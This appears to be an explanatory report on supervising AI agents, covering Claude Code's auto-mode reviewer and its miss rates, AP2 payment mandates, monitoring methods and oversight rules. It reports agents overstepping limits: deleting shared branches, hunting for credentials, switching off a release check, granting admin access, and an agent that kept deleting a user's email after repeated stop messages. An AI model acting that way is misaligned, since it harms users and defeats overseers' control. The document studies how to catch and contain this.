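| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who reviewed every action, with a 95% interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The automated-review result is also weak evidence about automated reviewers, because the model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants to decide. Required actions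 mostly went through in all three groups. Rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over 18 actions.

Most of the rules left the decision until the agent proposed an action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 went back to the participants, who approved 133 of them, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

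### Why the rules protected people less

Yan's explanation is weak commitment. An ask rule records that someone wants to decide case by case, and leaves each case undecided. Sixteen of the 35 rule-writers chose it for all four categories. This choice hurt them most with private information, where both actions were overreach and a never rule would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Only 10 people chose "never" there. The rule-writers could not have known what would come up that day, and someone who might want the agent to look up a bank payment has a reason not to choose "never".

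But weak commitment cannot explain the whole result. An ask rule only shows people a prompt that the first group saw anyway. If the rule-writers had approved each overreach action at the first group's rate, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than the first group did. So the rules did no damage overall, and the gap came from how people answered the prompts.

False security might explain those answers, though nobody has tested this. Someone who has just written four rules may assume that whatever still reaches them has passed some check. The automated-review group also saw a filtered set of actions and was less permissive, but Yan had told them that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, which gave them a reason to be suspicious. People who see a prompt because of their own ask rule get no such warning. Yan did not collect people's reasons, and the groups did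 not differ reliably in how much control they felt they had.

The groups also saw different prompts. People with a never rule for private information, who would probably have refused, got no prompt about private messages. This left a more permissive group to answer the prompt, and 17 of those 23 people approved. Across all 35 rule-writers, including the two whose allow rule covered it, the agent read the messages of 19 (54%), compared with 35% in the group asked to approve every action. Selection therefore inflates the 66.8% approval rate in the table, but it does not explain the lower blocking rate, which counts every participant and every overreach action.

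Some of the overreach may also have been welcome. All 31 rule-writers who got a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved it, as did 88% of the people who were asked to approve every action. The experiment counts each of those approvals as a failure to block. It is harder to argue that people welcomed a public post saying the user is travelling, which 15 of 31 rule-writers approved, or actions they had earlier ruled out. Of the overreach actions that came up as prompts, 56 matched examples that participants had said "never" to before the task, and participants approved 24 of those.

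The sample is small, and only the first participants were assigned to groups at random. Yan later recruited more people for the rules group alone, to even out the numbers. The gap between writing rules and approving everything was 25 points in the original random sample, so the later recruits did not create it, but that sample had only 16 rule-writers. The study was also a simulation that took about 11 minutes, and nobody could lose money or have their messages read. This may have made people in every group more permissive. One day is too short to show whether people tighten their rules after a bad surprise.

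People may have found the four categories too broad to commit to. A person who wants the agent to book a $35 airport ride, but not to buy a lounge pass, has no good answer for "spend money" except "ask". Only 18.6% of the rules in Yan's experiment settled a decision in advance, compared with about 44% of answers in the data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues, where participants answered about one piece of data and one tool at a time. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a strict comparison, but this contrast and the result from *Options, Not Clicks* both suggest that people commit more readily to narrow rules. Yan proposes having the system suggest such rules. After someone has approved several messages to the same person, it could offer a rule allowing messages to that recipient and keep asking about new recipients.

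### A gas bill the household's rules do not settle

The household's rules name companies and set dollar limits, so they are already narrower than Yan's. Suppose the January gas bill is $140, including $35 for a boiler repair plan that the company added when the contract renewed. The payee is on the list and the total is under $200, so the allow rule covers the payment. But the repair plan is a new purchase, and the household told the agent to buy nothing else.

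If the software applies the stricter rule whenever two rules match, as Yan's does, the agent refuses the whole bill and the household still owes $105 for gas it has used. If the software checks only the payee and the total, the agent pays the full bill and the household unknowingly buys a repair plan. The household might want the agent to pay the $105 and dispute the rest, but no rule permits that.

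Changing the rule for utility bills from allow to ask would send the bill to a person, who might see "Pay $140 to the gas company?" That looks like any other winter gas bill. In Yan's experiment, 19 of the 31 rule-writers who got a prompt about $12 travel insurance approved it, even though the prompt named the insurance. A better rule would make the agent ask whenever a bill contains a charge that was not on the previous one. To enforce it, the system would have to read each line of the bill. Someone would also have to think of the rule, and most households would probably do so only after paying for the boiler plan once.

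## How the system decides whether an action is covered

The system has to compare each proposed action with the user's rules. One method is to have a model judge whether the user authorised the action, which is mainly how auto mode in Claude Code works. Another is to write the limits as numbers and lists that ordinary software outside the agent can check, as in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol for purchases made by agents. A model can make some sense of "the usual groceries", though it will sometimes get it wrong. Ordinary software can reliably add up a week's spending, but it can't tell whether the household wanted what the agent bought.

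### What auto mode checks

Interactive terminal sessions of Claude Code have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic describes three routes an action can take:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files or searching text, run without review. So do actions that match a narrow allow rule the user has written.
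2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because developers can inspect them later through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
3. Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested version 2.1.288, reports the same exemption for project files.

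Auto mode follows the user's own rules only when they are narrow. A rule that allows any Python command would let almost anything run, so auto mode ignores it and sends those commands to the reviewer. The rule stays in the settings file and applies again when the user switches to another mode.

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, a model answers only "block" or "allow", under instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass at this stage. If the model answers "block", it rereads the same material and reasons step by step before it decides.

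The reviewer model's instructions contain more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, bypassing review, and interfering with other people's work. The reviewer checks an action against these rules, then looks for exceptions, such as installing a software package that the project already lists. Last, it considers what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. Organisations can edit the block rules, the exceptions and the list of services they trust. By default, the reviewer trusts only the code repository in use.

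The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to persuade the reviewer to approve an action. Leaving out tool results keeps planted instructions away from the reviewer, while a separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. The reviewer also has less information about where the agent's choices came from. For example, if the agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

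When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks a person to step in. If the agent is running in the background with no one to ask, it shuts down and leaves the job unfinished.

### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases of overreach. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and missed 17% of the overreach. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

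The table applies these rates to a hypothetical agent that takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are overreach. It also shows the results if auto mode stopped after the quick first answer, which wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreach.

| | Quick answer only | With the second, slower look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 | about 850 | about 40 |
| Overreach missed, out of 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

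The slower check prevents about 810 unnecessary blocks but lets through one more case of overreach. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because an agent that stops every few minutes is of little use for long tasks.

With both stages, auto mode would block about 48 actions, of which 40, or about five in six, would be harmless. Most of these false alarms would cause little disruption, since the agent usually finds another way to do the job. But at a rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would reach 20 after about 5,000 harmless actions, so a very long session could fall back to a person even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

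The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. The reviewer missed only 11% in Anthropic's later experiment with 1,053 testers, but the commands there were plainly dangerous, whereas in the 52 real cases the agent was trying to do something the user had asked for.

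### When a request looks like permission

In one case from Anthropic's post, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Some branches exist only on a developer's own computer, and others are on a server the whole team uses. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

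Auto mode should block this command because the request was vague and the deletion permanent. The agent chose a plausible reading of a short instruction, but it was the destructive one. Anthropic's internal log records a real incident in which an agent deleted branches on a server after misinterpreting an instruction.

The table gives more of Anthropic's cases. The last is from its August announcement, and the others come from the engineering post.

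| What the user wanted | What the agent tried to do | What the request left open |
|---|---|---|
| "Cancel my job" | Delete the job with the most similar name on a shared computing cluster | Which job, and whether it belonged to the user |
| A task that ran into a login error | Search through settings for other credentials | Whether those credentials were for this task |
| Help with debugging | Post a script on an outside code-sharing service | Whether the script was confidential |
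| A software release, which failed a preliminary check | Try again with the check switched off | Whether the agent could skip the check |
| Read-only access to billing | Assign a role with full administrative control | Nothing, because the request said "read-only" |

Only the billing case contradicts the user's words. In the others, the reviewer has to work out how far a request extends, which is where it most often fails. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified a command as dangerous because it would delete something or change infrastructure, but took something the user had said as consent. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer accepted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

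Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that justified its drawbacks. It also tested a version that received only tool calls, without the user's messages. That version missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The user's messages are the reviewer's best evidence that an action is legitimate, but they also lead it to miss overreach.

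Broad wording is a serious problem for standing policies. A reviewer could read "keep the repository tidy" or "buy the usual groceries" as approving a great many actions, hardly any of which the user has considered. As the rule ages, its wording becomes a weaker guide to the current case.

### Error rates on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test focused on this problem. The researchers built AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts about running software systems. Each prompt makes the user's goal clear but doesn't fully specify what the agent should act on, how much it may affect or how risky the work is. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with their own record of what the user had authorised.

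| | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| AmPermBench, all 253 actions | 81.0% | not given here |
| AmPermBench, the 160 actions the reviewer judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Anthropic's March tests | 17% | 0.4% |

Of the actions it judged, the reviewer blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these prompts a block gave almost no indication of whether the user had authorised the action.

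Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to a different workload. They made their prompts ambiguous on purpose, whereas most requests in a normal session are probably clearer. A person given only the prompt might also have struggled. The sensible response to many of these prompts would be to ask the user, and a reviewer that can only block or allow is poorly suited to that. The 81.0% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in daily use. Even so, the result is a good reason not to rely on the reviewer to interpret a loosely worded policy.

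The test dates from April, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the reviewer now receives details of which changes could be lost. It also checks whether code is going to a public or a private repository. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, Anthropic has added *hard denies*, which block the action even if the user asks for it. To proceed, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

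Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer before and after some of these changes by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. These results are encouraging about the reviewer's ability to catch malicious actions, but they are weaker evidence of how well it handles vague requests. The August announcement gives no new figure for the 52 real cases.

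### Limits that someone else checks

Fixed rules avoid the problem of interpretation only if they specify more than which tools an agent may use. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems for controlling agents, including auto mode, and found that they differed widely in how much access they left open beyond what the tasks needed.

AP2 sets limits on the details of a purchase. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and later contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure login. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which planted text redirects a model. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* therefore classifies every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker.

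The protocol relies on digital signatures. The agent has a private key for signing, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from that agent. When the user will be absent at the time of purchase, AP2's *Flow Examples* set out the following steps:

1. The agent works out what the user wants and drafts the limits.
2. A *trusted surface*, such as a screen in a wallet app, shows the limits to the user, who confirms them with a fingerprint or something similar. This screen must run on ordinary code, with no language model involved.
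3. The trusted surface creates two *open mandates*, which are signed sets of limits on future purchases. One limits the items and shops, and the other limits the payment. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
4. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a statement of the contents and price.
5. The agent signs two *closed mandates*, the records of this one purchase under the open mandates. They include a code computed from the shop's statement, which would no longer match if anyone changed the basket.
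6. The *credential provider*, often a digital wallet, checks the payment against the user's limits and releases a payment token for this purchase.
7. The shop checks the basket against the limits on items and shops. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this basket.
8. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts, which record either success or an error.

AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also requires ordinary code to perform every check, even if the shop uses a model to talk to customers' agents. An agent that has misread the user or been misled by planted text can still choose the wrong items, but it cannot persuade the credential provider to approve a $134 purchase when the limit is $120.

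### Writing the grocery rule as a mandate

Even the money part of the household's grocery rule takes some work to express in AP2. Its *Payment Mandate* can limit the size of each payment, the total spent, how often payments are made and which shops receive them. The limit on total spending applies to the whole mandate and does not reset each week.

If the household signed a long-lasting mandate for one payment a week of up to $120, the agent could place its Monday order but not its Thursday order, however small. To allow both, the household could sign a new mandate every week, with a budget of $120 and an expiry on Sunday night. It would then confirm one mandate a week instead of two orders, saving only one confirmation.

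"The usual groceries" is harder still. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the limits on a basket can include a list of shops and a list of items. The item list gives product codes and quantities, with acceptable alternatives for each item. A basket must match the whole list, so it fails if it lacks a listed item, such as coffee, or includes an unlisted one, such as a cake. The list applies to a single basket and cannot be split across two orders. It works well for "two tickets to this concert" but less well for groceries, because households don't buy exactly the same ones every time.

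If the household named only the shop and left out the item list, the agent could buy anything the shop sells. Developers can also define new kinds of limit, such as "only items this customer has bought in the last three months", which a shop could check against its own records. But a shop that doesn't recognise a limit must treat the purchase as failing it. AP2 then lets the shop bring the user back to approve the basket directly.

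### Two orders on a Thursday

Suppose the household names only the shop and signs a weekly budget of $120. The agent spends $64 on Monday. The table compares two baskets it might put together on Thursday. One contains $70 of things the family buys all the time. The other costs $52 and includes a $38 tin of speciality coffee, chosen because the shop has run out of the usual $9 brand.

| Check | Who makes it | $70 of familiar groceries | $52, including the $38 coffee |
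|---|---|---|---|
| Are the signatures valid and the mandates in date? | Credential provider and shop | Yes | Yes |
| Is this a permitted shop? | Credential provider and shop | Yes | Yes |
| Is the week's total within $120? | Credential provider | No, $134 | Yes, $116 |
| Does the household want these things? | Nobody | Yes | No |

The credential provider refuses the familiar groceries, so the agent must submit a new basket of $56 or less. It approves the basket with the expensive coffee. Every check works correctly both times, but the household would have preferred to have the familiar groceries approved and the expensive coffee refused.

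An item list would have blocked the coffee purchase, but it would also block the usual brand in a new pack size if the shop gave the pack a new product code. The household would have to choose between approving many harmless exceptions and accepting an occasional odd purchase. For groceries, most families would probably accept the odd purchase.

The budget limits the loss in any week to $120, whether the agent misunderstands the rule or an attacker takes it over. Auto mode's reviewer sets no such limit. Its 17% miss rate is an average over many actions, and a single miss could affect a trivial file or a production database. When the harm is financial, the main advantage of fixed limits is that they cap the loss even if every judgement about what to buy is wrong.

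### What a signed mandate proves

After a purchase, the mandates and receipts provide a record that is hard to forge. Mastercard worked with Google to develop a companion framework, Verifiable Intent, which links a user's identity to a key and records the approved limits as evidence. Banks, card networks and shops can check this evidence without relying on the agent company's logs, and each sees only the part it needs. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, describes AP2 as defining how people give consent and pass on authority, and Verifiable Intent as a way to prove that they did.

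The name overstates what the framework can do. Someone investigating the coffee purchase could establish that the household approved a $120 budget at this shop, that its own agent placed the order, and that the order stayed within the limits. But the household's complaint is that it never intended to spend $38 on coffee, and the mandate doesn't mention coffee. The evidence would help settle a claim that someone stole the agent's key or changed the price. In this dispute it would mostly help the shop, though who bears the loss is a separate legal question.

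The record is also only as reliable as the limits shown on the trusted surface. The agent drafts those limits, so the household still has to catch any mistranslation of its instructions before signing. The household has more reason to read a weekly mandate than the fiftieth approval prompt of the day.

The checks may also be less independent than they appear in the diagram of roles, because AP2 allows one company to perform several of them or all. The company that provides the agent may also run the trusted surface, sign mandates for the user and act as the credential provider. Ordinary code would still separate the model from the money. This protects against a confused or hijacked agent, but it offers less protection against a company that builds the checks badly or benefits when people spend more.

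AP2 also has far less track record than auto mode. In July 2026 Lumar, a company that analyses websites, listed it as in early pilots, with no verified production use by an outside company. The case for AP2 therefore rests on its design. Arithmetic and signature checks are well understood, but nobody yet knows how often households would set limits that are too loose, or how many would give up after having a few baskets refused.

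### Putting a model inside fixed limits

Model judgement and fixed limits fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use both. Auto mode already does this to some extent, since fixed lists let routine actions through before the reviewer sees them. Its hard denies still depend on the reviewer's judgement. They prevent the reviewer from accepting the user's request as a justification, but the reviewer must still recognise that an action would leak data. The credential provider's budget check doesn't depend on this kind of recognition.

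For the groceries, a model could review each basket before the agent signs the closed mandates. It would compare the basket with earlier orders and, if the coffee cost more than the $12 maximum the household had paid before, ask the household to confirm. If it missed the coffee, the loss could not exceed the $56 left in the budget. This works only if the model can do nothing to the policy except make it stricter. A reviewer that could raise the budget because a basket "looked reasonable" would repeat the mistake Anthropic found, of treating a vague instruction as consent.

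The same arrangement would help with the old branches. A fixed rule could limit deletions to branches on the developer's own computer, and a model could judge which of those are old. If the model guessed wrong, the developer might lose some work, but the team's branches on the server would be safe.

Other actions are harder to limit in advance. A household can restrict an email agent to certain recipients and cap how many messages it sends a day, but those limits can't prevent a reply to the landlord from giving away too much. A model or a person has to read the draft and judge that.

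## Supervision while the agent is running

A weekly budget limits how much the household's agent can spend, but nobody will know that the agent has switched to $38 coffee unless someone checks. People who no longer approve each action have seven main ways to monitor an agent and step in.

| Means | What triggers it | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation of exceptions | An ask rule applies, or the agent is unsure | The agent stops and the user decides | The agent is confident but wrong, or nobody answers |
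| Live monitoring | The user sees something odd while the agent works | The user interrupts or redirects the agent | The user is away or cannot keep up |
| *Veto window*, a period in which a person can stop an announced action | The agent announces what it will do | The user objects, or the action goes ahead | The user sees the notice too late |
| Review of a sample | A set date or number of completed actions | The user or an auditor reads some of them | The sample misses the error, or the harm is permanent |
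| Spending or rate ceiling | A total reaches its limit | Software blocks further actions | A harmful action stays under the limit |
| Undo | Someone discovers a mistake | The user or the software restores the earlier state | The action is irreversible, or other people have already relied on it |
| Stop control | The user wants everything to halt | Software outside the model ends the run | The command reaches only the model, or the halt leaves a job half done |

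Escalation and ceilings can restrain the agent even when nobody is paying attention. The other five measures work only if a person notices something, usually within a limited time.

### Questions from the agent and veto windows

An agent may escalate an action because a rule requires it to or because it cannot tell what the user wants. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people used its models in late 2025 and early 2026, found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval before acting.

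Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Counting its questions misses the times it should have asked but didn't. In Yan's test of sorting tools, the model was often confident when it was wrong, and a confident agent has no reason to ask. For important cases, using a trigger that ordinary software can check, such as a bill of $200 or more, is safer than relying on the agent to ask when it is unsure.

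Someone also has to be available to answer the agent. If a large electricity bill arrives while the family is on holiday, an agent under an ask rule leaves it unpaid until they see the question. With a veto window, the agent treats silence as consent and pays the bill if nobody objects in time.

Suppose the agent announces each grocery basket at 6 pm and places the order at 8 the next morning. If the household reads 80% of the notices in time and recognises 60% of the bad baskets it reads about, it will stop 48% of the bad baskets. A longer window would increase the share of notices read in time, but not the share of bad baskets recognised. If the agent had to ask for approval instead, it would not order any basket whose request went unread, whether the basket was good or bad.

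A veto window suits purchases where going without is worse than an occasional mistake, such as the weekly milk and bread. An ask rule is better when a wrong action would do more harm than a delay. In either case, software outside the model has to hold the order back.

### Who interrupts, and how often

Anthropic's study also measured how people's supervision of Claude Code varied with experience. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, in which the agent never stops for permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

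Anthropic concludes that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, so they have not necessarily given up oversight. The rise in interruptions supports this, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

The rise in interruptions is much weaker evidence that users supervise better. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing a prompt, whereas someone using auto-approval has to interrupt it. Switching to auto-approval would therefore raise the interruption rate even if nobody became more attentive. Suppose people interrupted 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under auto-approval. If auto-approved turns went from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall interruption rate would go from 5% to 9%, which would account for the whole increase. Such a wide gap between the two modes seems unlikely, so the switch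 probably explains only part of the rise.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. If something went wrong in 10% of a new user's turns and 20% of an experienced user's, and every interruption dealt with a real problem, the new user would catch 50% of the problems and the experienced user 45%. The experienced users may also have worked differently from the start. The study followed users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was a very heavy user.

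Many interruptions were ordinary steering. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person had enough help to continue alone.

Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as good news and the higher intervention rate among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring. Both readings may be right, but if so, the number of interventions alone can't show how good the supervision is. A better test would be to plant dangerous actions in auto-approved sessions, much as Anthropic later did with approval prompts, and count how many people stop the agent in time.

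The length of a turn also affects whether a user will watch it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch in full. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Few people will watch a screen for that long in case something goes wrong.

### How practitioners say they monitor agents

In an October 2026 study, Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they oversee their agents. The 107 people who answered could choose several methods.

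| Method | Share who use it |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set constraints in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

The first and fourth answers add up to more than 100%, so at least ten people both interrupt their agents and sometimes leave them largely unwatched. Most respondents (70.1%) said they pay closer attention when a task is important or risky, and 31.8% said they supervise less once an agent has proved reliable.

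Deadlines also affect how closely people supervise an agent. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something described reading none of the code, testing that it worked and shipping it. Such a test can show that the program runs, but it may not reveal that the agent also changed another project. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed a second one too.

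Watching also has limits for people who have time to do it. Of all 115 respondents, 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. Some agents hand parts of a job to other agents, and one interviewee said it was impossible to perceive what those other agents were doing. Some respondents (42.1%) sometimes skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or stopped reading it early because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information. More than half wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, which would let them check it later.

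The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits and did not test whether any method caught more mistakes. Anthropic points out that software is also unusually easy to supervise, because people can run it and compare versions before releasing it. People have no comparable way to test whether an agent's email to their landlord revealed too much.

### The inbox deletion of February 2026

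Summer Yue, Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026), lost control of her own agent in February 2026, even though she was watching it. The fullest first-hand account is in her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced with a description of her screenshot.

Yue had asked her OpenClaw agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for more. According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction in the process.

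The agent then began deleting old messages in bulk. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini where it was working.

Yue's instruction, like an OpenClaw standing order, existed only as text in the model's context. The diagnosis of the cause is her own, but it fits what happened. An agent can lose such a rule partway through a job, and the user may not find out until the agent breaks it.

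Yue noticed the problem within minutes, which is about as good as live monitoring gets, but her messages were more text for the model to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told her OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". None of the four messages in her screenshot consisted of that word alone. If the commenters were right, she had a working way to stop the agent, but she needed to know the exact wording and remember it while the agent was deleting her emails. A large button that ends the program would be easier to use in a hurry.

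Her earlier success with the agent also misled her. In a reply quoted by PC Gamer, she said she "got overconfident" because the arrangement had worked on the test inbox for weeks. By her account, the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, so she might never have seen this failure on the smaller test inbox, however long she tested.

The safest arrangement would have been to let the agent read messages but give it no means of deleting them. It could still have produced the list of suggestions she asked for.

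### Ceilings and undo

If Yue's agent did need to delete messages, a limit on deletions could have reduced the damage. If the email software had paused the agent after 20 deletions in an hour, Yue would have lost at most 20 messages while she ran to the computer, whether or not the agent remembered her instruction.

Rate ceilings work well against an agent that repeats a mistake quickly, but they don't prevent a single serious mistake, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. A low ceiling can also make legitimate work impractical. At 20 deletions an hour, deleting 5,000 old newsletters would take 250 hours. A user could set a higher limit for moving messages to the trash and forbid the agent to empty it.

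That distinction works because moving a message to the trash is usually reversible. One command in Yue's screenshot was to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Gmail normally holds trashed messages for 30 days, so someone who notices in time can restore them. Someone who checks only every three months may find them permanently deleted.

Undoing one action can also disturb later ones. If an agent damages a shop's database on Monday and the shop restores Sunday's copy on Wednesday, the shop may lose two days of genuine orders. Some actions also have effects outside any system the user controls. For example, a user who deletes a sent email from their own mailbox cannot undo its effect on a recipient who has read it.

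### Reviewing a sample afterwards

An agent that sorts email or labels transactions may take thousands of small actions, far more than anyone will read. The user can review a random sample instead, but a small sample is likely to miss rare errors.

Suppose each action has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer recognises every error they see. The chance that 30 actions are all correct is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so someone who reviews 30 actions has about a 26% chance of finding at least one error. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

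| Share of actions that are wrong | Chance of finding an error in 30 | In 100 | In 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

Real reviewers don't recognise every error they see. If they recognised only 60%, roughly the rate for per-action approval in Yan's experiment, the 26% would fall to about 17%.

A sample without errors is also weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Under OpenClaw's example policy for social media, the owner stops reviewing each post after 30 days. An agent that posts once a day and gets one post in twenty wrong still has a 21% chance of making no errors in that time.

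How the user selects actions to review matters because an agent's errors often come in runs. An agent that misreads a rule on Tuesday may repeat the mistake all day. Someone who reads 30 consecutive actions from Monday will miss these errors, whereas a random sample from the whole week gives every action the same chance of review. The user can also sample some kinds of action more heavily, such as payments to new companies.

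Checking a sample of the agent's actions works best when the actions are numerous, similar and easy to reverse. One misfiled email does little harm, and finding it may reveal a badly worded rule that the user can correct for all later emails. A household with two grocery orders a week doesn't need to sample, because it can read every receipt in a few minutes.

Irreversible actions need to be checked beforehand, because a later review can't undo the harm. They may be rare enough for this to be practical. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by other developers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about 80 of every 10,000 actions would be irreversible. A reviewer who checked 30 of the 10,000 at random would have a 79% chance of missing all of them. But a person could reasonably approve the 80 one by one, with much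 less risk of approval fatigue than if they had to approve all 10,000.

A model made those classifications from the context of single calls, so 0.8% is a rough estimate. It is also an average over very different agents. An agent that answers customers' emails all day might take an irreversible action every few minutes, and its owner would have to limit what it can write or whom it can write to, or accept some mistakes.

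### What the Singapore consensus asks for

In May 2026, researchers, companies and government institutes attended an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore. The meeting led to a consensus report on research priorities, which had more than 100 contributors, including Yue, and to a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

The contributors accept that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. They ask for human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, along with live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. People should also be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any time, through controls that the agent cannot tamper with. Developers should build these controls outside the model's reasoning, so that stopping an agent does not depend on whether it understands a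 message.

The companion report gives developers the job of building ways to intervene and the organisations that use agents the job of deciding when to do so. It makes whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary. For a household, that might mean the email service has to restore deleted messages, even though another company made the agent.

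The contributors also favour relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible in principle, but Yue's test inbox shows that a successful trial may not demonstrate reliability. The trial should involve the same kind of work at the same scale as the intended use, and reviewers should check enough actions to detect the errors that matter. A reviewer would have to check 299 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error from an agent that gets 1% of its actions wrong.

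None of this is binding. The contributors describe the main report as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. Their priorities include research into how oversight changes in real use.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act creates a legal duty of human oversight, but the duty does not apply yet and will cover only *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* will require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. Some will be built into the product, and the *deployer*, the organisation using it, will carry out others.

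The people assigned to oversight must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

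The article contains no general requirement to approve each action, so a standing policy could comply. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Halting an agent immediately may not leave it in a "safe state". If it has moved half of a company's customer records to a new system, for example, stopping there could leave both copies incomplete. The provider has to work out in advance how the agent can finish or reverse the current step safely.

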